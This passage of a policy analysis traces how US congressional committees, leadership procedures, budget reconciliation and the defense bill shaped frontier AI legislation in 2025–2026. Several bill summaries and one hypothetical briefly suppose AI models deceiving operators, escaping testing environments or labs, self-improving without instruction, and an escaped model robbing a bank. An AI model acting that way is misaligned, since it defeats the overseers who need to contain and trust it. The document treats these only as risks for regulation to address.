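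Cruz could have tried to report a bill with Republican votes alone. The bill would then have needed at least seven Democratic votes to end debate on the Senate floor, and Cantwell's opposition would have made those harder to get. Thune wasn't sure his bill would get "any traction." His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote in the short time before the recess, and several Republican senators said their party's policy lunch that week had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

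This is good evidence that committee rivalry was not the main obstacle in the Senate. Thune could put a bill on the floor without any committee's approval, and he was working with the chair of the committee that had the best claim to it. The disagreement was between the two party leaders of a single committee, over how strict the rules should be and what would happen to state law.

On October 7 Cantwell published her own six-point framework, without legislative text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as loss of control and AI agents "escaping secure testing environments." The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would also have to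 report serious incidents, including any in which a model unsafely improved itself without human instruction.

This went much further than her 2024 bill, which would have made NIST's tests voluntary. But it still gave NIST the main job, so her committee could keep the bill. A committee aide said that testing whether a model can design a nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while an outside company could test whether the model deceives its operators. If the final bill gave the weapons tests to the Energy or Defense Department, the committees overseeing those departments would want to be consulted. The aide also mentioned criminal penalties, which would interest the Judiciary Committee, though Commerce could still receive the whole bill.

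### Three proposals that chose the Commerce Department

After the election, sponsors in both chambers published stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, compares three of them and finds that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

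- **The revised FRONTIER Act** still sets no binding federal safety standards. According to Faisal, developers with more than $5 billion in yearly revenue would undergo outside evaluations, and the government could order them to correct serious risks that they had ignored. An assistant secretary would lead the new office. The July bill let the Secretary of Commerce fill the top post alone, but the Senate would have to confirm the assistant secretary.
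- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- **The MONITOR Act**, by Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

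The sponsors' committee seats do not explain why they all chose the same department. Schiff sits on Judiciary, and none of the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act sat on Energy and Commerce in 2026. If they had mainly wanted to win jurisdiction for their own committees, Schiff could have put a licensing system in the Justice Department, and Jacobs, who sits on Armed Services, could have given the evaluations to the Pentagon. De Figueiredo's model predicts that members will write competing bills to win jurisdiction, but these members wrote bills that would mostly go to committees they did not sit on.

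The choice strengthens the two commerce committees' claim to lead but does not settle it, because the new office's location within the department will also matter. The department's export control bureau, for example, answers to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. The revised FRONTIER Act would require Senate confirmation, which would help Senate Commerce in particular because that committee would probably hold the hearings on nominees.

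The table below compares the main proposals. The committees in the last column are predictions, except for the 2024 bills and the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Main remedy | Agency | Committee most likely to lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Institute bills (2024) | Voluntary tests | NIST | House Science; Senate Commerce |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Compulsory tests before release | Energy Department | Senate Commerce |
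| Lieu and Moran | Kill switches and shutdown orders | Homeland Security Department | House Homeland Security or Energy and Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Commerce Department | House Energy and Commerce |
| Cantwell's framework (October 2026) | Binding standards and continuous tests | NIST | Senate Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Evaluators inside companies; liability | Commerce Department | House Energy and Commerce |
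| MONITOR Act (late 2026) | Approval before release | Commerce Department | Senate Commerce |

### How much of this was a turf battle?

In late November the *New York Times* reported that turf battles between committees and the general pace of legislating were slowing bipartisan efforts to regulate AI. Faisal, summarizing that report, went further and wrote that turf fights, "not policy," were blocking the country's first frontier AI law. The same article lists disagreements over whether testing should be mandatory and whether federal rules should override state ones, and notes that Trump might refuse to sign a bill. It doesn't name any bill that one committee held up because of a dispute with another.

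Several committees did claim AI in general. In March 2026 the chairs of House Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science joined Johnson and Scalise in promising to act on a White House framework, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). The joint promise suggests that the chairs were cooperating, at least in public. It may also show that they were paying little attention to frontier risks, because the framework concentrated on children, creative work, censorship and communities affected by data centers.

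Rivalry among the bills' sponsors looks mild too. On September 16, ten House members wrote to their leaders asking for urgent action on AI. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists the signers, including Trahan, Obernolte, Lieu, and two of the members who would publish the SAFE AI Act in November. They asked for bills to move through the committees of jurisdiction and noted that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Members fighting over which committee should lead would have had trouble agreeing on such a letter.

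Chairs could still have argued about jurisdiction in private, and reporters who talk to congressional staff every day may know of disputes that never produced a document. The public evidence supports a different explanation for most of these bills:

| Proposal | What happened | Explanation that fits best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Institute bills | Committees in both chambers approved them; neither chamber voted | None of the three. Leaders did not schedule votes |
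| Romney's bill | Introduced two weeks before the Congress ended | None of the three. It came too late |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Sponsors were still asking for a vote a year later | Neglect by the responsible committee, or a reluctant chair |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Had too little support for a floor vote in September | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Stayed in Energy and Commerce without a markup | A reluctant chair, whose party leaders agreed with him |
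| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Still under negotiation in September | None of the three. The parties disagreed within one committee |
| Revised FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts | Published after the election or shortly before the Congress ended | Too early to tell |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to supporting the idea that catastrophic risk has no lead committee. A committee had jurisdiction over the bill, but no senator on that committee had written it or made it a priority. The bill probably went to Commerce, and if so, Cruz's preference for lighter regulation may explain the inaction just as well.

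The FRONTIER Act is the clearest case, and a committee had a claim to the risk it addressed. Its sponsors wrote it for the Energy and Commerce Committee, where four of them sat, and the parliamentarian referred it there. The committee had full authority to approve the bill, but that authority also allowed its chair to wait.

The SAFE AI Act may be a better test of committee rivalry in 2027. Its liability rules would give House Judiciary a strong claim to part of the bill. Judiciary has usually favored letting victims sue, whereas Energy and Commerce has usually preferred agency enforcement. If both committees want to write the rules on who pays when a model causes harm, they could clash in a way they did not in public over the frontier bills of 2026.

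## Laws made outside the ordinary committee route

Guthrie could keep the FRONTIER Act off his committee's agenda, but a reluctant chair cannot block every route to making law. Party leaders can take over a subject, and sponsors can attach a measure to a bill that is likely to pass anyway. Since 2023, members have tried to make AI policy through closed meetings run by the Senate majority leader, a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes, and the annual defense bill.

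### Schumer's forums and the 2024 roadmap

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, decided that ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December he held nine "AI Insight Forums" with one other Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Senators met in private for hours with executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first forum, and the eighth covered "doomsday scenarios."

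The forums had no power to receive or report a bill. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap in which they mostly asked the existing committees to act. They endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require frontier models to be tested before release, but did not propose such a requirement.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue against this approach in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings to the public. In their view, he gave technology executives extraordinary access, left no full public record and produced a report with little on safeguards. They also think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why Congress needed to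 act.

Schumer defended the forums by arguing that hearings teach senators little about a technical subject, since each member gets about five minutes and often asks about something different. Senators could also ask basic questions more easily without cameras in the room. Public hearings continued alongside the forums, and the Judiciary and Rules committees each held hearings on AI that autumn.

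The complaint about access is stronger than the claim that secrecy killed bills. Klobuchar's election bills went through the committee in public and still failed on the floor. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, but he could have promised floor time for whatever the committees approved. He also didn't set deadlines for the committees, although O'Neill had done so for Carter's energy plan.

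The roadmap deserves little credit for the committee votes on the election bills and Cantwell's AI Safety Institute bill, because the sponsors had introduced all of these bills before it came out.

### A moratorium in the budget bill

Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for bills on taxes and spending. Its main attraction is that Senate rules limit debate on such a bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it without the 60 votes that a contested bill normally needs. It works as follows:

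1. The House and Senate adopt a budget resolution, which tells certain committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts.
2. Each of those committees writes and approves its own part of the bill.
3. The Budget Committee combines the parts and may not change their substance.
4. Each chamber debates and votes on the combined bill.

The budget resolution sets dollar amounts but lets the committees choose the policies. In 2025 it told House Energy and Commerce to reduce the deficit by at least $880 billion over ten years, and most of the savings came from Medicaid. The committee's text also contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Jedidiah Bracy of the privacy association IAPP reported that May that the text would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The same section gave the Commerce Department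 $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI.

Energy and Commerce could write the moratorium because it handles interstate commerce and the House has no rule that limits a reconciliation bill to budget matters. The committee approved its part of the bill 30 to 24, and the House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

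The Senate has a stricter rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy, or that lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote it. The provision is then removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, raised this problem before the House committee had voted, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement*.

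Cruz, who chaired Senate Commerce, rewrote the moratorium to fit the rule, changing it from a nationwide ban to a condition on certain federal broadband money. States would have to pause their AI laws only if they accepted the money. His first version put states' shares of an existing $42 billion program at risk. After the parliamentarian asked for changes, he tied the pause to a new $500 million fund, though Cantwell warned that the wording still endangered the older money.

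Marsha Blackburn objected that the moratorium would threaten Tennessee's law protecting musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and personal likeness, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

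The moratorium was less unpopular than that vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed, and other Republicans had no reason to defend a provision that was sure to lose. But the vote does show a weakness of using reconciliation to pass controversial policy. Senators can force votes on amendments to a budget bill, and a simple majority can remove a provision. On an ordinary bill, the majority leader can usually prevent such votes.

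A law requiring AI developers to test their models would also run into the Byrd rule. Fines for skipping the tests would raise some revenue, but only as a side effect. Congress could copy Cruz's approach and offer federal money to developers that accept testing, but the largest companies could easily refuse it. A tax on untested models would fit the rule much better, though it would put Ways and Means and Finance in charge.

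### How a measure gets into the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and approves funding levels for the armed forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the fiscal year 2027 bill as the 66th in an annual series. The act is the best-known must-pass bill, meaning one that Congress is expected to pass every year or by a deadline, so members try to attach many other kinds of measures to it.

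The two Armed Services committees write the first drafts. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the House committee approved its version 44 to 12 in June 2026 after a 14-hour markup, and that the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9 after a week of closed sessions.

Other members can then propose amendments. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which ones get a vote, and members have little time to discuss them. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the 2027 bill, debate is limited to 10 minutes for an amendment considered alone and 40 minutes for a group. In the Senate, the Armed Services leaders collect the amendments they have agreed to in one large "managers' amendment," which the full Senate may never debate. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) reported that senators did not plan to bring that year's bill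 to the floor.

The chair and ranking member of each Armed Services committee lead the negotiations over the final text of the National Defense Authorization Act. Lobbyists know this. For example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to those four people. Both chambers usually vote on the negotiated text without changing it.

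By custom, the four negotiators ask the leaders of another committee to approve any measure in that committee's jurisdiction. A chair who dislikes the measure can therefore keep it out of the defense bill without holding a vote or giving a public reason. Party leaders can override the objection, but they rarely want to delay the bill for an unrelated provision.

After preemption failed in the budget bill, President Trump and several Republican leaders wanted the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 to override state AI laws. Thune called the idea "controversial" in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*. The compromise text, released in December 2025, ran to more than 3,000 pages and left preemption out after resistance from both parties, according to MeriTalk. Republicans controlled both chambers, but they needed Democratic support because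 a defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Chip export controls

House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking have jurisdiction over bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sits on both Senate Banking and Senate Armed Services, so he also has a say in the first draft of the defense bill.

In 2025 Banks got the GAIN AI Act into the Senate's defense bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer their most advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the negotiators dropped it. Banks later said the company's lobbying cost $5 million.

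For fiscal year 2027, senators attached three bills:

| Bill | Main provisions |
| --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Gives allies 150 days to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China |

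The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. In July, Senator Jim Banks' office announced that the Senate's text of the National Defense Authorization Act included his AI OVERWATCH Act (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By September, Senate Armed Services Chair Roger Wicker had agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the managers' amendment, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The MATCH Act was also in the package.

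Opponents had the whole autumn to respond, because the Senate did not take up the defense bill before the elections. A trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google urged congressional leaders to leave the Chip Security Act out of the bill. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on chips. In November, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt asked Congress to pass the defense bill without chip controls (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

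Tim Scott, the chair of Senate Banking, first signaled support for the measures on December 3, when he endorsed them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and had needed only Scott's approval. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

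On December 5 the chip controls were close to becoming law, but Congress had not passed them. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. The controls could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was, even though it had also been in the Senate's version.

Supporters still needed Scott's approval, but the defense bill spared them a separate committee vote and fight for floor time, and it gave them a deadline. A chair can block a measure by staying silent, but when every other negotiator has agreed, people know whom to blame. Guthrie faced no such pressure over the FRONTIER Act because no one needed his answer to finish a larger bill.

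### Safety rules for the Pentagon

The defense bill's AI safety provisions mostly concern the military's own systems, as one would expect if the bill favors risks that members can describe as military or trade problems.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). One created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including systems more capable than any at the time. Another barred the Defense Department from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Even the provisions that ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, praised in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* were about how military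 and intelligence agencies use AI.

The Senate committee's bill for 2027 goes further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would:

- require military AI and autonomous weapons to have human supervision and a way for operators to stop them;
- set standards for testing these systems before use;
- create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses;
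- forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its own policy, so the final law may be weaker.

The frontier AI bills would require developers to test their systems, report incidents and have a means of shutting a system down. The defense bill would apply the same ideas only to systems the Pentagon uses. Its rules would not cover an incident in which a company's experimental model copied itself out of the company's laboratory if the military had never used that model.

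Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican on Energy and Commerce, tried to use the defense bill to address loss of control of AI at private companies. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), submitted in June, covered AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or disable it. It would have let two or more developers agree to delay such a model without breaking antitrust law, provided they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC. In court, the companies would have had to prove they acted in good faith and only for security reasons.

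*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the 2027 defense bill. Schiff and Banks also introduced a separate bill in July, and *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (PolicySoup, 2026) shows that it was referred to Judiciary, the committee that handles antitrust. Supporters of such an exemption argue in Just Security that fear of antitrust lawsuits discourages companies from taking enough time to check new models. An exemption would allow companies to slow down together but would not require any of them to test or delay a model.

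### A civilian AI law inside a defense act

The defense act for fiscal year 2021 is a counterexample because it contained a civilian AI law that came largely from the House Science Committee. That law required NIST to write a voluntary framework that any organization could use to manage AI risks.

The House Science Committee kept its claim to the subject after letting the Armed Services committees include its bill in the defense bill. In June 2026 it considered a text that would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation by amending the same part of the 2021 act. A similar bill, listed by the tracking site Bill Sponsor, would also amend that part. A committee can therefore pass a measure through the defense bill and still keep its claim to later bills on the same subject.

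A general safety measure can therefore go into a defense bill if the committee with jurisdiction wants it there. The table compares how some measures would fare. Its entries are predictions, except for the chip controls and the Pentagon's tests, which were already in the Senate's defense bill.

| Measure | Budget reconciliation | Defense bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of AI that the Pentagon uses | Poor fit | Good fit; Armed Services can write them itself |
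| Chip export controls | Poor fit | Good fit if the leaders of Banking and Foreign Affairs agree |
| Money for NIST to test models | Good fit | Possible if the leaders of Science and Senate Commerce agree |
| A tax on untested models | Good fit | Poor fit, because the tax committees would probably object |
| Compulsory tests for all frontier developers | Poor fit | Possible if the leaders of both commerce committees agree |

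Formally, compulsory tests need much the same permission as chip controls. The chip bills had strong support in both parties, and one of them won a unanimous House committee vote, so they might have done well as part of any bill that was advancing. It is hard to separate the effect of that support from the effect of the bills' focus on China and national security, which is a large part of why both parties liked them.

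A testing duty would affect many more domestic companies and would reopen the dispute over state laws, so more people would have a reason to object. Both Guthrie and Cruz, or Cruz's successor, would have to approve it. Limiting the duty to AI that the Pentagon buys would give the Armed Services committees jurisdiction, but it would leave out models that only civilians use.

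## Proposals for a congressional committee on AI

Attaching a measure to the defense bill leaves the existing committees in charge of AI. In autumn 2026, four Democratic senators proposed a new committee on AI. In public, they said much more about the risks it would examine than about whether it could report bills to the floor. Without that power, the new committee would depend on the chairs of other committees to act on its ideas.

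### The proposals

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona made the most detailed proposal. In September he asked the Senate's two party leaders to support a bipartisan select committee from the start of the next Congress. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, the two parties would share leadership of the committee, which would have subpoena power and produce "actionable legislative recommendations." It would cover national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and AI's energy demand. Gallego made the request soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that companies were rushing to build AI that can improve itself.

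On September 29, Gallego introduced a resolution to create the committee, according to Targeted News Service. His letter seems to describe a committee that would pass its ideas to the standing committees, since Congress usually asks for recommendations from panels that cannot report bills. In late November he still wanted a single select committee, which he presented as a way to speed up technology legislation, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026).

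Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted such a committee because Congress was struggling to keep pace with the technology. John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea again in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). His proposed committee would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" and keep attention on AI. He also hoped it would persuade voters to trust Democrats on AI, which might make Republicans less eager to join.

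Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Members of both chambers would examine AI and develop bipartisan legislation, while existing committees would get a stronger role in overseeing the industry. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

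*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, an essay from the think tank Center for American Progress, also favors a joint panel but gives it a narrower purpose. It focuses on the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI.

In the House, Jay Obernolte had been asking for a select committee since early 2025. He and Ted Lieu had led a bipartisan task force of 24 members, which published 89 recommendations in December 2024 and then disbanded. Obernolte wanted a "nucleus" of members to turn the recommendations into bills, according to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*. He would also have accepted a working group, but he said existing committees were resisting the idea. By 2026 he was sponsoring frontier AI bills through those committees instead.

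| Proposal | Chamber | Role its sponsors described | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallego's select committee | Senate | Subpoenas, hearings and legislative recommendations | Resolution introduced |
| Luján's select committee | Senate | Help Congress keep pace with AI | Public call |
| Hickenlooper's select committee | Senate | Complement existing committees | Suggested in a letter |
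| Van Hollen's joint committee | Both | Examine AI and develop legislation | Sponsor lost the leadership race |
| Center for American Progress's joint select committee | Both | Address automated AI research | Published proposal |
| Obernolte's select committee or working group | House | Turn the task force's recommendations into bills | Sponsor working through existing committees |

Two other bodies have similar names but different jobs, and neither would take a bill away from any committee. The House Democrats' AI commission serves one party. It exists to "craft the Democratic policy and legislative agenda on AI," according to the Office of Congressman Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock have proposed a commission to advise Congress on the ethics of new technologies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock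 Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* describes the commission as "non-regulatory."

### Objections and the leadership vote

The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports Cruz's objection that moving AI out of the standing committees "makes no sense." Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, asked for specifics. Democrats in line to become chairs worried that a new committee would disrupt work already under way.

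Cruz chaired Senate Commerce, the committee with the most to lose, but his objection also has a practical basis. The committee's staff already know the laws that a testing requirement would amend. A new committee would have to learn them, while Commerce would still oversee the rest of NIST's and the FTC's work.

Wyden's request was fair, since senators were using the name "select committee" for panels that could have very different powers. The prospective chairs also had work to protect, such as the AI framework Maria Cantwell had published in October. But she could continue with it alongside a panel that only held hearings, so she would mainly have reason to object to a panel that could take the bill from her.

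Schumer beat Van Hollen 38 to 12 in a secret ballot on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The result hurt the joint committee's prospects, though senators were not voting directly on the committee. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) describes a contest mostly about whether the party needed a new face. Some senators withheld public support from Schumer while negotiating for committee seats or leadership posts, which gave him another reason not to upset the committees.

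Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs. He took a similar approach in 2023, when he expected each committee to contribute proposals on AI in its own field. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reported that he had predicted a legislative package within "months," but the package never came. He may do better with Democratic chairs who already have draft bills, but the earlier attempt gives little reason to expect that asking every committee for ideas will produce a single law.

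Ambition may explain some of the support for a new committee. Gallego, Luján and Hickenlooper all entered the Senate in 2021 or later, and under the seniority system they could wait many years to chair a major committee. Luján and Hickenlooper were willing to risk some of the authority of their own committee, Commerce. A new committee would create a chair, subcommittee posts and staff for senators who now have few of them. MPR News reports that the lack of opportunities to advance was a top concern for some Democrats during the leadership race.

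### Investigating AI or writing the law

If the Senate creates an AI committee that can only investigate, the committee could subpoena test results, question executives and publish a recommended bill, such as the imaginary one that requires developers to test their models before release. A senator would then introduce the bill, the parliamentarian would most likely refer it to Commerce, and Cantwell would decide whether to hold a markup.

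If the committee could receive referrals and report bills, the parliamentarian could refer the bill to it instead. The committee could then amend the bill and put it on the Senate's calendar without Cantwell's approval. The referral would also set a precedent for later bills, which a committee that only investigates could not do by holding hearings.

Subpoena power alone would not make a new AI committee much more useful in 2027, because Democratic chairs of existing committees gain that power on January 3. Hendrix and Jackson list a series of AI investigations that Democrats have already planned. Hakeem Jeffries, for example, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. A new committee's advantage would be a staff that worked only on AI. If one escaped model robbed a bank and another disabled a hospital, that staff could investigate what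 the two incidents had in common.

Public hearings would also answer part of the complaint that Hickok and Rotenberg made about Schumer's closed forums.

A committee with the power to report bills is harder to create, mainly because of who would object. The Senate can create a select committee by resolution, without the House or the president, but opponents can filibuster the resolution, so Democrats would need some Republican votes. Changing the list of subjects in Rule XXV would be harder still, because ending debate on a change to the Senate's standing rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting. Both chambers would have to agree to create a joint committee.

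### The Senate Intelligence Committee, 1976

Before 1976, a few senior members of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and usually asked few questions. In 1975 the Senate created a temporary committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and had opened Americans' mail. It lacked the power to report bills to the Senate, and recommended creating a permanent committee with that power.

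The Senate Rules Committee wanted the permanent intelligence committee to have no power over legislation. Senators negotiated a stronger version, and John Stennis, the chair of Armed Services, tried to keep the Pentagon's intelligence agencies out of the committee's jurisdiction. The Senate voted him down 63 to 31, then created the Select Committee on Intelligence by 72 to 22.

The compromise gave the new committee real authority while leaving the older committees a share of it:

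- **Jurisdiction.** The Intelligence Committee got sole authority over bills on the CIA. It shared authority over the Pentagon's intelligence agencies with Armed Services and over the Federal Bureau of Investigation's intelligence work with Judiciary.
- **Referral.** When either side reported a bill on a shared subject, the other could ask for up to 30 days to consider it.
- **Membership.** Eight of the 15 seats went to members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary.
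- **Term limits.** No senator could serve for more than eight years, partly so that members would not grow too close to the agencies.

The arrangement soon produced the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required court orders for much domestic wiretapping of suspected spies. The Senate passed its bill 95 to 1 after both the Judiciary and Intelligence committees approved it. The Intelligence Committee also began writing an annual bill to authorize intelligence spending.

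The Senate Intelligence Committee's record as an overseer is mixed. In 2014 it published a harshly critical report on the CIA's torture of prisoners. But after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, the committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have let the program continue with new limits. The leaders of the judiciary committees wrote a stricter bill, and a version of it ended the bulk collection in 2015. Because the committees shared jurisdiction over surveillance, Congress had an alternative when the intelligence committee defended the agency it oversaw.

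The Senate removed its eight-year limit on Intelligence Committee service in 2004, after the commission on the September 11 attacks argued that members needed longer to build expertise. The same argument would apply to an AI committee, because new members would find the subject difficult, but longer service would also give AI companies more time to build relationships with them.

### Homeland security, 2002 to 2005

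Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 by combining 22 agencies. In January 2003 the House set up a select committee, chaired by Christopher Cox of California, to oversee the new department. This committee could report bills, but it was temporary and its members included the chairs of several committees that stood to lose jurisdiction.

King testified to one of its subcommittees that July. He recommended making the select committee permanent and giving it primary authority over the department. Other committees would get referrals with deadlines, under a written agreement that the parliamentarian's office would draft at the Speaker's request. Members would come from the standing committees and keep the seniority they had earned there.

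He also proposed moving specific agencies. The table compares his proposals with the rules the House adopted in January 2005, when it made Homeland Security a standing committee.

| Agency or subject | King's proposal in 2003 | House rules in 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transportation security | Move to Homeland Security | Moved |
| Customs | Move to Homeland Security | Moved, except for customs revenue |
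| Immigration | Move to Homeland Security | Judiciary kept immigration policy and enforcement away from the border |
| Coast Guard | Move to Armed Services | Transportation and Infrastructure kept most of it |

King had warned the subcommittee that it was "virtually impossible" to get a majority to agree to significantly change their own committees' powers. His warning was a little too strong, since the House did transfer some authority. But the older committees kept many of the subjects they cared about most, and each could still claim part of a broad bill on the department.

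The commission on the September 11 attacks reported in 2004 that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended one main oversight committee in each chamber. The House made its committee permanent six months later, but the complaints continued, and by 2010 officials counted 108 congressional panels with some oversight of the department. Like the 1979 count of energy panels, these totals exaggerate the number of committees that could stop a bill.

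The effect on legislation is easier to see in the department's authorization bill, through which Congress would review and update the department's legal powers as a whole. The committee produced narrower laws, such as a port security act in 2006, but Congress never enacted a comprehensive authorization. In January 2017 eight House chairs signed an agreement on how to divide the work, much like the one King had suggested 14 years earlier. The House passed the authorization bill that July, 386 to 41, but the Senate never voted on it.

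The agreement may have helped more than the new committee did. It resembled the letters that chairs exchange over single bills, except that it settled the terms in advance. The chairs of the committees that handle AI could sign a similar agreement in January 2027 without creating a committee or changing any rule. Such an agreement would be most useful in the House, because the Senate usually sends a bill to only one committee.

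### Global warming, 2007 to 2010

In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted faster work on climate change than she expected from John Dingell, who had become chair of Energy and Commerce. Dingell represented a Michigan district with many autoworkers. Pelosi proposed a select committee, which Dingell called as useful as "feathers on a fish." They settled on a committee that could investigate but had no authority over legislation, and Ed Markey became its chair.

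Markey's committee could not change the law, but it held dozens of hearings and exposed a delay in regulating greenhouse gases. In 2008 it subpoenaed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for documents on whether these gases endangered the public. A finding that they did would have required the agency to regulate them. The EPA eventually let members read a draft that supported such a finding, but the Bush administration never issued one.

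The House passed a climate bill in June 2009, by 219 to 212. Markey and Henry Waxman had written it in the Energy and Commerce Committee. House Democrats had voted 137 to 122 the previous November to replace Dingell with Waxman as the committee's chair. That change probably did more for the bill than the select committee did, because it removed a cautious chair from the committee that controlled the text. The Senate never passed the bill.

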